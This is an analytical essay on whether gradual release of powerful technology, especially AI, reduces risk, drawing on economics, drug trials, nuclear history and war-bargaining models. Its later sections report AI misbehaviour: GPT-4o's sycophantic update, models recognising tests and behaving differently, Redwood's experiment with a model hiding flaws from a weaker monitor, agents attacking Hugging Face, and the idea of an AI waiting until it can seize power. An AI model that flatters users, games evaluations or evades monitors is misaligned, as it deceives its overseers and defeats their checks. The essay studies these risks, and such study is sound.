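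The same logic holds without a sharp threshold. If the risk at each moment is proportional to the gap, the jump and the ramp are equally dangerous overall. If the risk rises with the square of the gap, the ten-year ramp carries about a third of the jump's cumulative hazard. In general, steps reduce the overall danger when doubling the gap more than doubles the risk, and increase it when the risk less than doubles.

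### Preparation that does not follow automatically

In the model, people respond to any gap, however small. In practice, many people prepare only after somebody notices a threat. Suppose that society ignores every gap below 30. The ten-year ramp, which would otherwise have peaked at 20, now produces no response for three years, until the gap reaches 30. After that, people do just enough to hold it there, and it stays at 30 after the ramp ends. People respond to the jump at once, but they stop preparing when the gap has fallen to 30. The ramp still has the lower peak, but a danger with a threshold of 25, which it would have avoided, now lasts indefinitely. In this version, people start responding at the same gap on both paths, but slow change might also weaken their alarm.

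Other preparations take a fixed time, however badly people need them. If society always catches up two years late, a jump leaves a gap of 100 for two years, while a ten-year ramp leaves a gap of at most 20. The total gap is again 200 in both cases. But a ramp that takes less than two years does not reduce the largest gap, because capability rises by the full 100 points before the first preparations are ready.

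A fixed lead time can also start before release. If people hear of a technology two years in advance, believe the news and know how to prepare, even a sudden release need not leave a gap. For preparations of this kind, early disclosure helps more than gradual release, and it exposes nobody to the technology in the meantime.

### Workers and the speed of adaptation

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2022) uses real data to study a related problem, whether governments should soften the arrival of automation and foreign competition for the workers who lose by it. Its model economy consists of "islands", each representing a type of job or part of an industry. A new technology can do the work of some islands more cheaply, and its cost keeps falling. Wages on those islands fall with it, while wages elsewhere rise. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a steady rate α, because finding another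 job or learning new skills takes time. After *t* years, a share e^(−α*t*) of them is still there, the same curve as the gap after a jump.

Lehr and Restrepo show that a temporary tax on the new technology raises overall welfare, even if the technology eventually makes everyone better off. The best tax is higher when the technology pushes wages down a lot and when the affected workers have had to cut their spending sharply. It is also higher early on, when most of those workers have not yet been able to change jobs, and falls to zero as they do.

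For routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and factory work, Lehr and Restrepo estimated that automation lowered the incomes of affected workers by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000, with a recovery by 2025. In their least gradual scenario, the best tax on automation would have been 10–12.5 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 4 percent by 2020. A later version of the paper (Lehr and Restrepo 2024) lowered the initial tax to 7.5–10 percent and the 2020 tax to 1 percent. It also cut the estimated welfare loss to affected workers from 6–8 percent to 1–3 percent. The revised paper still supports some tax, but the size of the tax depends on how one models households.

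Their estimates of α matter more here because α plays the same role as *k*. Only 2.7 percent of workers in routine jobs moved out of disrupted work each year, and only 1.8 percent of those facing Chinese competition. If *k* were 0.027 instead of 0.5, a ten-year ramp would lower the largest gap from 100 to just 88, and halving it would take a ramp of almost 60 years. Retirement helps a little, since the 2024 version also replaces 2 percent of workers each year with newcomers who start in unaffected jobs. At that combined rate, the largest gap under a ten-year ramp would be about 80. A few years between releases might therefore be plenty for a software company but would hardly help a middle-aged clerk.

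Starting in 1990, Colombia's government cut effective tariffs by 37.5 percent in two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it should still have had a quarter of the original tariffs in place ten years after the reform began. The fast cut would have been right only if workers had changed industries at about 20 percent a year, but the estimated rate was 3 percent.

The Colombian government had planned a gradual reform. It sped up because it feared that, if change came slowly, opponents would stop the reform halfway and firms would not restructure. Lehr and Restrepo's calculation of the best tariff accounts for neither risk. If firms do wait for a visible threat before restructuring, the best path is faster than the calculated one.

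They apply their argument for gradualism to the use of a technology, not to its invention. A small tax on automation mostly discourages uses that were barely worthwhile, so it reduces output only slightly, and it raises revenue to share out. Slower invention makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. They estimate that 50 percent slower technical progress would have lowered welfare by 0.42 percent for automation and 0.05 percent for Chinese imports, even without any taxes. When workers can save, the best policy in the 2024 version is close to announcing the technology and then holding it back for about five years, so that people can save and look for other work. This supports holding back a finished technology more than it supports releasing weak versions early.

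The study shows why the peak can matter even in an ordinary economic adjustment. Losing a third of one's income usually hurts more than twice as much as losing a sixth, so spreading a loss over time, or over more people, reduces the harm. Lost wages are not a decisive event, though, and a government that could identify displaced workers and pay them directly would have no reason to slow anything down.

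### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has proposed a way to gain time that does not depend on making each step small. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide spread. During that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

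Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. She thinks this cannot work for long. The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Franck's committee could propose rationing uranium ore in 1945 because a bomb needed a large amount, and that amount would stay large enough to track.

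In the model, a buffer lets preparedness rise before exposure begins. If defenders start work when a capability first appears and attackers get it *B* years later, the gap at that point is *J*e^(−*kB*) instead of *J*. Cumulative exposure falls by the same proportion, which no ramp can achieve in the simple model. With *k* at 0.5, however, a four-month buffer would leave 85 of the 100 points, and a seven-month buffer would leave 75. Getting below 50 would take 1.4 years. This assumes that the few who have the capability during the buffer do no harm with it, and that defenders start on the first day.

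Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide spread of a capability, for example by keeping the strongest models private for a time. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so preparation starts before the first model has them. Her example is trials that measure how much a model helps people trying to make biological weapons.

She admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also excludes the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. This exclusion matters a great deal to anyone worried about a decisive event, because in the standard example the first system capable of causing the catastrophe might cause it, and a delay before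 other people obtained a copy would not help.

### How far open-weight models trail

For misuse, researchers can estimate the buffer by measuring how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capability score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better.

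That method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of resampled results. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months. Epoch gives two further reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and companies do not always release their strongest closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

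The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that recent open-weight models are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched the best closed models of February. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

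AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to be shrinking. Epoch's general measure of the lag rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026. The two use different tests, and the change in Epoch's figures is small, so neither establishes a firm trend.

Hacking ability also gets cheaper as it spreads, as expected from Toner's argument. One run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

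The buffer may be longer for the most dangerous skills. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, the best open-weight model at hacking so far, still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. It could not turn software flaws into working attacks at the hardest levels, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

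These lags measure the spread of models without enforceable safeguards. Attackers can also use a closed model as soon as it is on sale if they can get around its developer's restrictions, so the buffer against them lasts only as long as those restrictions hold.

### How long repairs take

The open-weight lag of four to seven months sounds long enough to repair software. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. In the 2026 edition, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). The lag is about three to five times as long. If organisations really halved the number of unrepaired flaws every 43 days, about 14 percent would remain after four months and 3 percent after seven.

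Organisations do much worse than that with the flaws that most need repair, those that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be in use by attackers. According to the same report, organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of them, down from 38 percent the year before. The median of 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that were fixed, because a median over all of them can't be calculated when fewer than half have a repair date. The typical completed repair therefore fits easily into the buffer, but most of the listed flaws stay at least partly open.

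The 43 days also exclude the time needed to find the flaw and write the patch. Giving defenders early access to a strong model, as some developers have done, can help with both, but a hospital, for example, still has to install the patch on its computers.

In Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), Verizon blames slow patching on the volume of work, saying there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". SecurityWeek reports that the median organisation had 50 percent more of the listed flaws to patch than a year earlier. Verizon's data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI does not explain the backlog. If AI finds many more flaws, repair teams that are already behind will face a longer queue.

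Limiting how much work people can do shifts the simple model's result in favour of steps, because spreading the work out then lowers the total gap as well as the largest gap. Suppose preparedness can rise by at most 20 points a year. After a jump of 100, people work at full capacity for three years before the gap is small enough that the limit no longer matters, and the total gap is 290 instead of 200. The ten-year ramp never requires more than 10 points a year, so its total stays at 200.

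Much of what Toner wants done during a buffer takes far longer than patching. For biological threats, her list includes stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and a universal flu vaccine, which scientists have sought for decades. Workers would need even longer to adjust. At the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimate for routine work, fewer than 2 percent of affected workers would have moved to something else after seven months.

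## What early steps teach, and where the lessons stop

Extra time helps people only if they know what to prepare for. Altman's second claim for gradual release was that people learn this from real use. Suppose a product has a hidden fault that harms one user in a hundred. Selling it to a million people at once would harm about 10,000 of them, while starting with 1,000 buyers would harm about ten and let the company repair the product before selling more. Starting small helps only if the fault shows up at that scale, somebody notices it before the next step, and the company can still stop.

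### Rules that make the next step wait

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) covers the release of genetically modified organisms, such as crops, into the environment. Its preamble sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers loosen containment and increase the scale of release gradually, going further "only if evaluation of the earlier steps" indicates that it is safe. A new crop might move from a greenhouse to a small isolated plot, then to larger field trials, then to sale. Before sale, it must pass field tests in the ecosystems its use could affect. The preamble is not binding on its own, but the directive's articles require a risk assessment before any release.

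According to the preamble, living organisms can reproduce and cross borders even when people release only a few, and the effects may be irreversible. Starting with a small plot therefore limits the damage only if the plants stay in it.

Drug trials follow a stricter version of the same rule. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, revised in 2017, healthy volunteers normally start on a dose too low to have the drug's intended effect. One person in each group takes the drug first, and researchers watch for a set period and review the results before treating the rest. They review each group's results before giving the next group a higher dose. If one volunteer has a serious adverse reaction, or two in the same group have severe reactions that are not classed as serious, dosing stops and the researchers may not try that dose again. Where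 harm rises steeply with the dose, the agency advises smaller increases. A trial's plan can allow for a longer review between groups, but shortening the review always requires a formal amendment.

The agency revised these rules after a death in a French trial, according to FDAnews' *EMA Takes Risk-Management Approach to Initial Human Trials in Revised Guidelines*. In the trial, held in Rennes in January 2016, earlier groups had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and repeated doses of up to 20 mg a day, without serious harm. A volunteer in the next group, which took 50 mg a day, fell ill on the fifth day. The others in his group took another dose the next morning, and several of them were also hospitalized. The earlier groups had provided evidence about single doses and lower daily doses, but not about taking 50 mg every day.

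Steps can also follow one another too quickly. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a drug trial that requires 48 hours of safety data before each dose increase, when a serious reaction may not appear until the seventh day. Researchers who raised the dose every two days would have raised it three times by then. To catch a harm before the next step, developers have to wait at least as long as the harm takes to appear, which could be years for some technologies.

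### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails at an unknown rate *p* and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and after 3,000, below 1 in 1,000.

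Drug regulators use this rule when a side effect is discovered only after a medicine is on sale. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, they prefer it to counting voluntary reports, although it can make a side effect look more common than it is. If a trial of 3,000 people missed a reaction that affects one person in a million, the rule would still put its frequency at up to 1 in 1,000.

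If *n* uses have gone without failure and the next stage involves *m* more, the bound allows as many as 3*m*/*n* failures in that stage. A company that goes from 1,000 clean uses to 100,000 could therefore see up to 300 failures. It might accept that if each failure is small and repairable, but a decisive event needs to happen only once. To keep the upper bound on its chance in the next stage at 1 percent, *n* would have to be 300 times *m*, whereas in staged release each stage is usually larger than the last. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but confidence in that has to come from understanding the system, not from the record alone.

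The bound also applies only to the same system in the same conditions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds two questions for any trial that reports no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. AI developers often cannot give reassuring answers. They update their models, and users keep finding new uses for them. The uses are not really independent either, because every copy of a model has the same faults. A million harmless conversations about cooking provide almost no evidence about what happens when somebody asks the same model to attack a power station.

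### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Whether to release early also depends on where the knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analysed an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful. A planner starts with a probability μ that it is. If it is, the disaster arrives at a random time, at a rate of λ a year. As long as nothing happens, the planner grows more optimistic:

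dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ)

If the disaster happens, each industry that has switched has a probability η of being unable to switch back. An industry that is stuck suffers damage proportional to what the technology can do. The planner should switch an industry only when this year's gain exceeds the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology (μλη) multiplied by the cost of being stuck.

In the paper's worked example, μ, the probability that the technology can cause a disaster, starts at 20 percent. If it can, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries could not return to the old technology, and damages range from one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best path takes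 about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it improves 1.8 points faster, the best path takes almost 60. Under the paper's formula, the first industry should wait about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly when it could do great damage. Faster improvement makes a later disaster more damaging, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that a delay of some years matters little by comparison. Where the damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster improvement leads to faster adoption, though the best path is still gradual.

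The slow path also depends on the assumption that learning requires only time. In the model, the planner becomes just as confident after ten years whether every industry has used the technology or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also say that early use might increase risk or teach people about it, and leave both possibilities to future work.

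Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that assumption. His model has two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner can discover harm only through use. If the technology is harmful and the planner adopts it at a rate *x* between 0 and 1 in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm is *x*. Full adoption in the first period therefore shows for certain whether the technology is harmful.

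Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology. Full adoption yields *b* − μ*d* on average in the first period. If the technology proves harmless, which has a probability of 1 − μ, the planner continues and gains *b* again. If it proves harmful, the planner withdraws it. With δ as the weight on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* > 0, or μ < (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*)

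(Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the last denominator, but the payoff in his proof gives a plus.)

With *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and δ = 0.9, a planner who cannot learn would adopt the technology only if the chance of harm were below 33 percent. Being able to learn raises that limit to 49 percent. At 45 percent, a planner who can learn expects to lose 0.35 in the first period but gain about 0.5 in the second.

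If adoption is irreversible, whether learning raises or lowers early adoption depends on how optimistic the planner is initially. With the same numbers and a 30 percent chance of harm, a planner who cannot learn would adopt fully, while a planner who can learn would start at about 59 percent adoption. If the chance of harm is 35 percent, the planner who cannot learn would not adopt at all, and the one who can would start at about 46 percent. The table compares early adoption with and without learning.

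| How harm comes to light | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | More early adoption | Less for an optimist, more for a pessimist |
| Through time or laboratory work | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans had in mind harms that a society survives, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. His case for early use depends on the planner being able to respond afterwards, which is impossible after a decisive event. A developer therefore has good reason to learn from use when it can withdraw a weak system and its failures would be tolerable. If the first failure might be permanent, the developer should learn as much as it can before release, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

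Weak versions seem to avoid this choice because they produce evidence from real use while keeping the damage low. But that evidence is useful only if the stronger version fails in a similar way.

### A fault that tests missed

Gans expects laboratory learning to work when the process is the same in the laboratory as in the world, as it largely is for medicines and building materials. He expects it to work less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. For instance, a study of a social media algorithm might find no short-term harm but miss what happens once everyone uses it.

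An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had a fault of this kind. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. Some posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas or applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

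In a review published that May, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

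A larger trial of the same kind might not have helped, since the people giving the ratings were the ones being flattered. Release exposed the fault because users compared their conversations in public and some objected. This supports Altman's claim that real use teaches developers things they would otherwise miss. But the step was large, since the update reached ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users within about two days. The mistake did fairly little harm mainly because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version to restore. One of its planned changes was an optional early testing phase for volunteers, which would add the smaller step this release lacked.

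### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded about 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about five, according to Ord, or six, according to other accounts.

The bomb's main fuel was lithium combined with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Lithium has two natural forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing. They removed much of it, but it still made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb. The fastest neutrons also split lithium-7, which produced tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. Ord notes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.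 Radioactive fallout spread over a far larger area than planned and sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The United States had already tested a hydrogen device in 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons. Castle Bravo, in 1954, was expected to yield less. But the earlier device used liquid deuterium, with no lithium in its fuel, so it could not have revealed the mistake. A release plan that measures steps only by strength would have classed the 1954 test as the safer of the two. It is more useful to measure a step by how much of the system is new, though this is harder to put into a rule.

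The designers learned from the accident, and lithium-7 became the standard main ingredient in later American hydrogen bombs. The mistake was serious, but people survived it and could correct the theory.

### A test that could not be tried in miniature

The builders of the first atomic bomb faced a possible mistake that nobody would have survived. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller led a group studying whether a fission explosion could set off a much larger fusion explosion. Teller realised that the bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He wondered whether the heat might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, and whether the reaction would then spread around the world. Oppenheimer told Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

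A cautious series of tests could not have answered this question. Ordinary explosives were not hot enough to start fusion, and there was no practical way to build a weak atomic bomb first. If Teller had been right, the first test hot enough to reveal the danger would have set off the runaway reaction. The group had to rely on calculation, which soon convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction was impossible, because heated air loses energy as radiation faster than fusion can replace it. The danger had seemed real only because Teller's first assumptions were so pessimistic.

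Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Wartime secrecy kept anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculations, and the people who made them wanted the bomb to be possible. Ord suggests the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. The German programme seems to have got less far in answering the safety question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control and getting no final answer.

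For Ord, Castle Bravo is evidence about how far to trust the 1942 result. Physicists from the same programme, with more time and a better understanding of fusion, still made a serious error. Suppose that a calculation puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, that one calculation in a hundred of this kind contains a serious flaw, and that a flawed one would leave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then

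0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong, so independent checking reduces the risk far more than a further refinement of the answer would. The comparison with Castle Bravo may be a little harsh, because a threefold error in energy would not necessarily have overturned a conclusion with a wide safety margin. But outsiders had no way to check how wide the margin was.

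### The argument that there is only one critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that advanced AI will present the same difficulty without the reassuring calculation. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI systems into those that could not overpower humanity even if they tried and those that could. If a weaker system has goals that its makers did not intend, people can notice, switch it off and try again, but a stronger system with such goals may leave nobody alive to do so.

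Any method of making AI safe must therefore be developed on weaker systems and then work the first time on a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot bring the probe back if something fails in conditions the tests did not reproduce. For AI, the crucial condition that tests do not reproduce is a real chance to seize power. A system without that chance may behave well for that reason alone, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

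This argument holds even without a sudden jump in capability. If developers release a thousand models, each slightly stronger than the last, one of them will still be the first that could win. The rule of three cannot bound the risk from that model, because *n*, the number of earlier trials with such systems, is zero. Developers may not know which release is the first that could win. The capability needed to win also depends on how well society has prepared, so adaptation can raise that threshold but cannot guarantee that the next model falls below it.

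Soares made a version of this objection to Altman in 2023, after Altman shared a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* with him. Soares did not expect the release of weak systems to help with problems that allow only one attempt. Altman had written in the draft about avoiding such situations, but in the published version he promised only to minimise them, which is easier to defend.

Paul Christiano, who once led an OpenAI team working to make language models follow human intentions, agreed in a 2022 response to Yudkowsky that people must get the first critical attempt right. But he rejected the idea that they can learn little from earlier experiments and failures. In his view, researchers can study deception, hidden goals and loss of control in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, much as engineers in other fields learn from prototypes.

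Clara Collier, an editor who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, argued that its reasoning depends on a rapid jump in capability that Yudkowsky and Soares do little to defend. If progress is slow enough, the last system before the line will closely resemble the first one past it, and people will have studied the earlier system for months. They could also use it to help control the stronger one. Redwood Research, a California group that studies AI safety, tested this kind of control in 2023. Its researchers had a strong model write programs and try to hide flaws in them, while a weaker, trusted model picked out suspicious programs for people to inspect. This caught many of the attempts, though the experiment covered only short programming problems.

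These replies are strongest if dangerous behaviour appears early and openly. Some already has appeared, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI that tries to escape before it can succeed gives its developers something to study and everyone else a reason to worry. The replies are weaker if an AI understands its situation well enough to wait. In that case, the last model before the line and the first one past it might have almost the same abilities but behave very differently, because only the second has a realistic chance of success.

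Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a smooth path does not provide a second attempt, but that does not make the critical attempt almost certain to fail. Its chances depend on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over, which neither side can measure in advance. Gradual release can improve those chances by producing more lessons, provided that developers have time to use them and do not treat years of good behaviour as proof of safety.

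### Models that recognise tests

For lessons to carry over, a model must at least behave the same way in tests as in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 conversations and other records, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

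Other experiments from the same year suggest that some models not only recognise tests but also behave differently because of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, identified patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When its researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Apollo Research, a British testing group, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take forbidden actions in secret. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it was less likely to act covertly when it did, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these experiments, and the ability to distinguish tests from real use has become more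 common, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model is able to recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, that a safe model always passes, and that a dangerous model passes 5 percent of the time when it does not recognise the test. If a dangerous model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If it recognises the test 80 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 81 percent of the time overall, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 8 percent.

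Repeating a test does not help much if the model recognises it every time. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations, or study the model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. Early release has an advantage over laboratory tests because it provides evidence from real use. But ordinary users rarely give a model a chance to take control of anything important, so even a long, accurate record of use may not include the situation that matters most.

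## Sudden shifts of power and the incentive to strike first

A new technology can cause a catastrophic war before anyone uses it. If it is about to make one state much stronger than its rivals, they may start a preventive war while they still have a chance of winning. A slow enough shift of power removes much of the reason to do so. How slow the shift has to be depends on how damaging a war would be and how much leaders care about the distant future.

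### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

War harms both sides, so two states that agree about who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. A state that expects to grow stronger could promise never to use its new strength to demand more, but no court or police force could hold it to that promise, as the political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Once it is stronger, it will gain by demanding more, and its rival knows this in advance.

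In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, would have had to give way. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

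### The size of step that keeps the peace

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly income of a disputed region. A is the rising state. In period *t* it demands a share *x_t*, and B either accepts the remainder or goes to war. Whoever wins the war takes everything from then on. The other symbols are:

- *p*₁, A's chance of winning a war now
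- *p*₂, A's chance of winning from the next period onwards
- *c*_B, what a war costs B, paid once, in units of one period's income
- δ, between 0 and 1, the weight B gives to the next period compared with this one

With δ at 0.9, an income of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, today.

From the second period on, A demands as much as it can without provoking B to fight. Fighting then would give B (1 − *p*₂)/(1 − δ) − *c*_B. A leaves B exactly that much, so it demands

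*x*₂ = *p*₂ + *c*_B(1 − δ)

In the first period, the most A can do to keep the peace is to demand nothing. B then receives 1 immediately and 1 − *x*₂ in every later period, which is worth 1 + δ(1 − *x*₂)/(1 − δ) in total. Fighting at once would give B (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*_B. B attacks if fighting is worth more. Substituting for *x*₂ and simplifying gives the condition for war:

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*_B(1 − δ)²

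Suppose that δ is 0.9 and a war costs B one period's income. If A's chance of victory is about to jump from 0.5 to 0.9, A will later demand all the income. Peace is then worth at most 1 period's income to B, while fighting is worth 4, so B attacks. If A's chance rises only to 0.55, A will later demand 0.65 of each period's income, and peace can be worth up to 4.15 to B. A can then avoid war by demanding no more than 0.15 in the first period, compared with the 0.6 it could have demanded if its power had not been about to grow.

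| A's chance of victory | δ | δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ | *c*_B(1 − δ)² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.01 | War |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.9 | −0.005 | 0.01 | Peace |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.0445 | 0.0001 | War |

The last two rows have the same small step and differ only in how much B cares about the future. When B cares more, one generous period cannot make up for a permanent loss. Starting from 0.5, the largest step that keeps the peace is about 6.7 percentage points when δ is 0.9, but only about half a point when δ is 0.99.

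The same condition applies to each step of a longer ramp, because A always leaves B with exactly what B would get by fighting. If δ is 0.9, A can therefore climb from 0.5 to 0.9 in five steps without a war. If δ is 0.99, A needs 58 steps, which would take 58 years at one step a year.

Dividing the same shift in power into smaller, more frequent steps does not make it safer. When periods are shorter, the discount factor δ for each period is closer to 1, and the largest safe step shrinks accordingly. Peace depends on how far power shifts in a year compared with how steeply leaders discount the future. If rivals look a decade ahead, a company that releases a slightly better military technology every month makes the shift no safer than one large release a year would.

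### When war does lasting damage

A very patient state in Fearon's model looks past the cost of war because it pays that cost only once. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumed instead that war destroys a fraction *d* of the disputed value for good. He also let the declining state make the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase by Δ, a patient rival attacks when

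Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

A single increase of up to *d*/(1 − *d*) is therefore safe, however much the rival cares about the future. The limit is 11 percentage points if war would destroy 10 percent of the value, and 43 points if it would destroy 30 percent. In the second case, even the jump from 0.5 to 0.9 would not start a war.

Powell showed that this is one case of a more general problem, which also appears in models of coups and civil wars. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and the declining side could each secure by fighting, and *V* the total value of peace. Bargaining breaks down when

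δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *V* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left-hand side is how much the rising side's position improves in one period, and the right-hand side is how much peace saves compared with fighting. Fighting starts when the improvement is larger than the saving.

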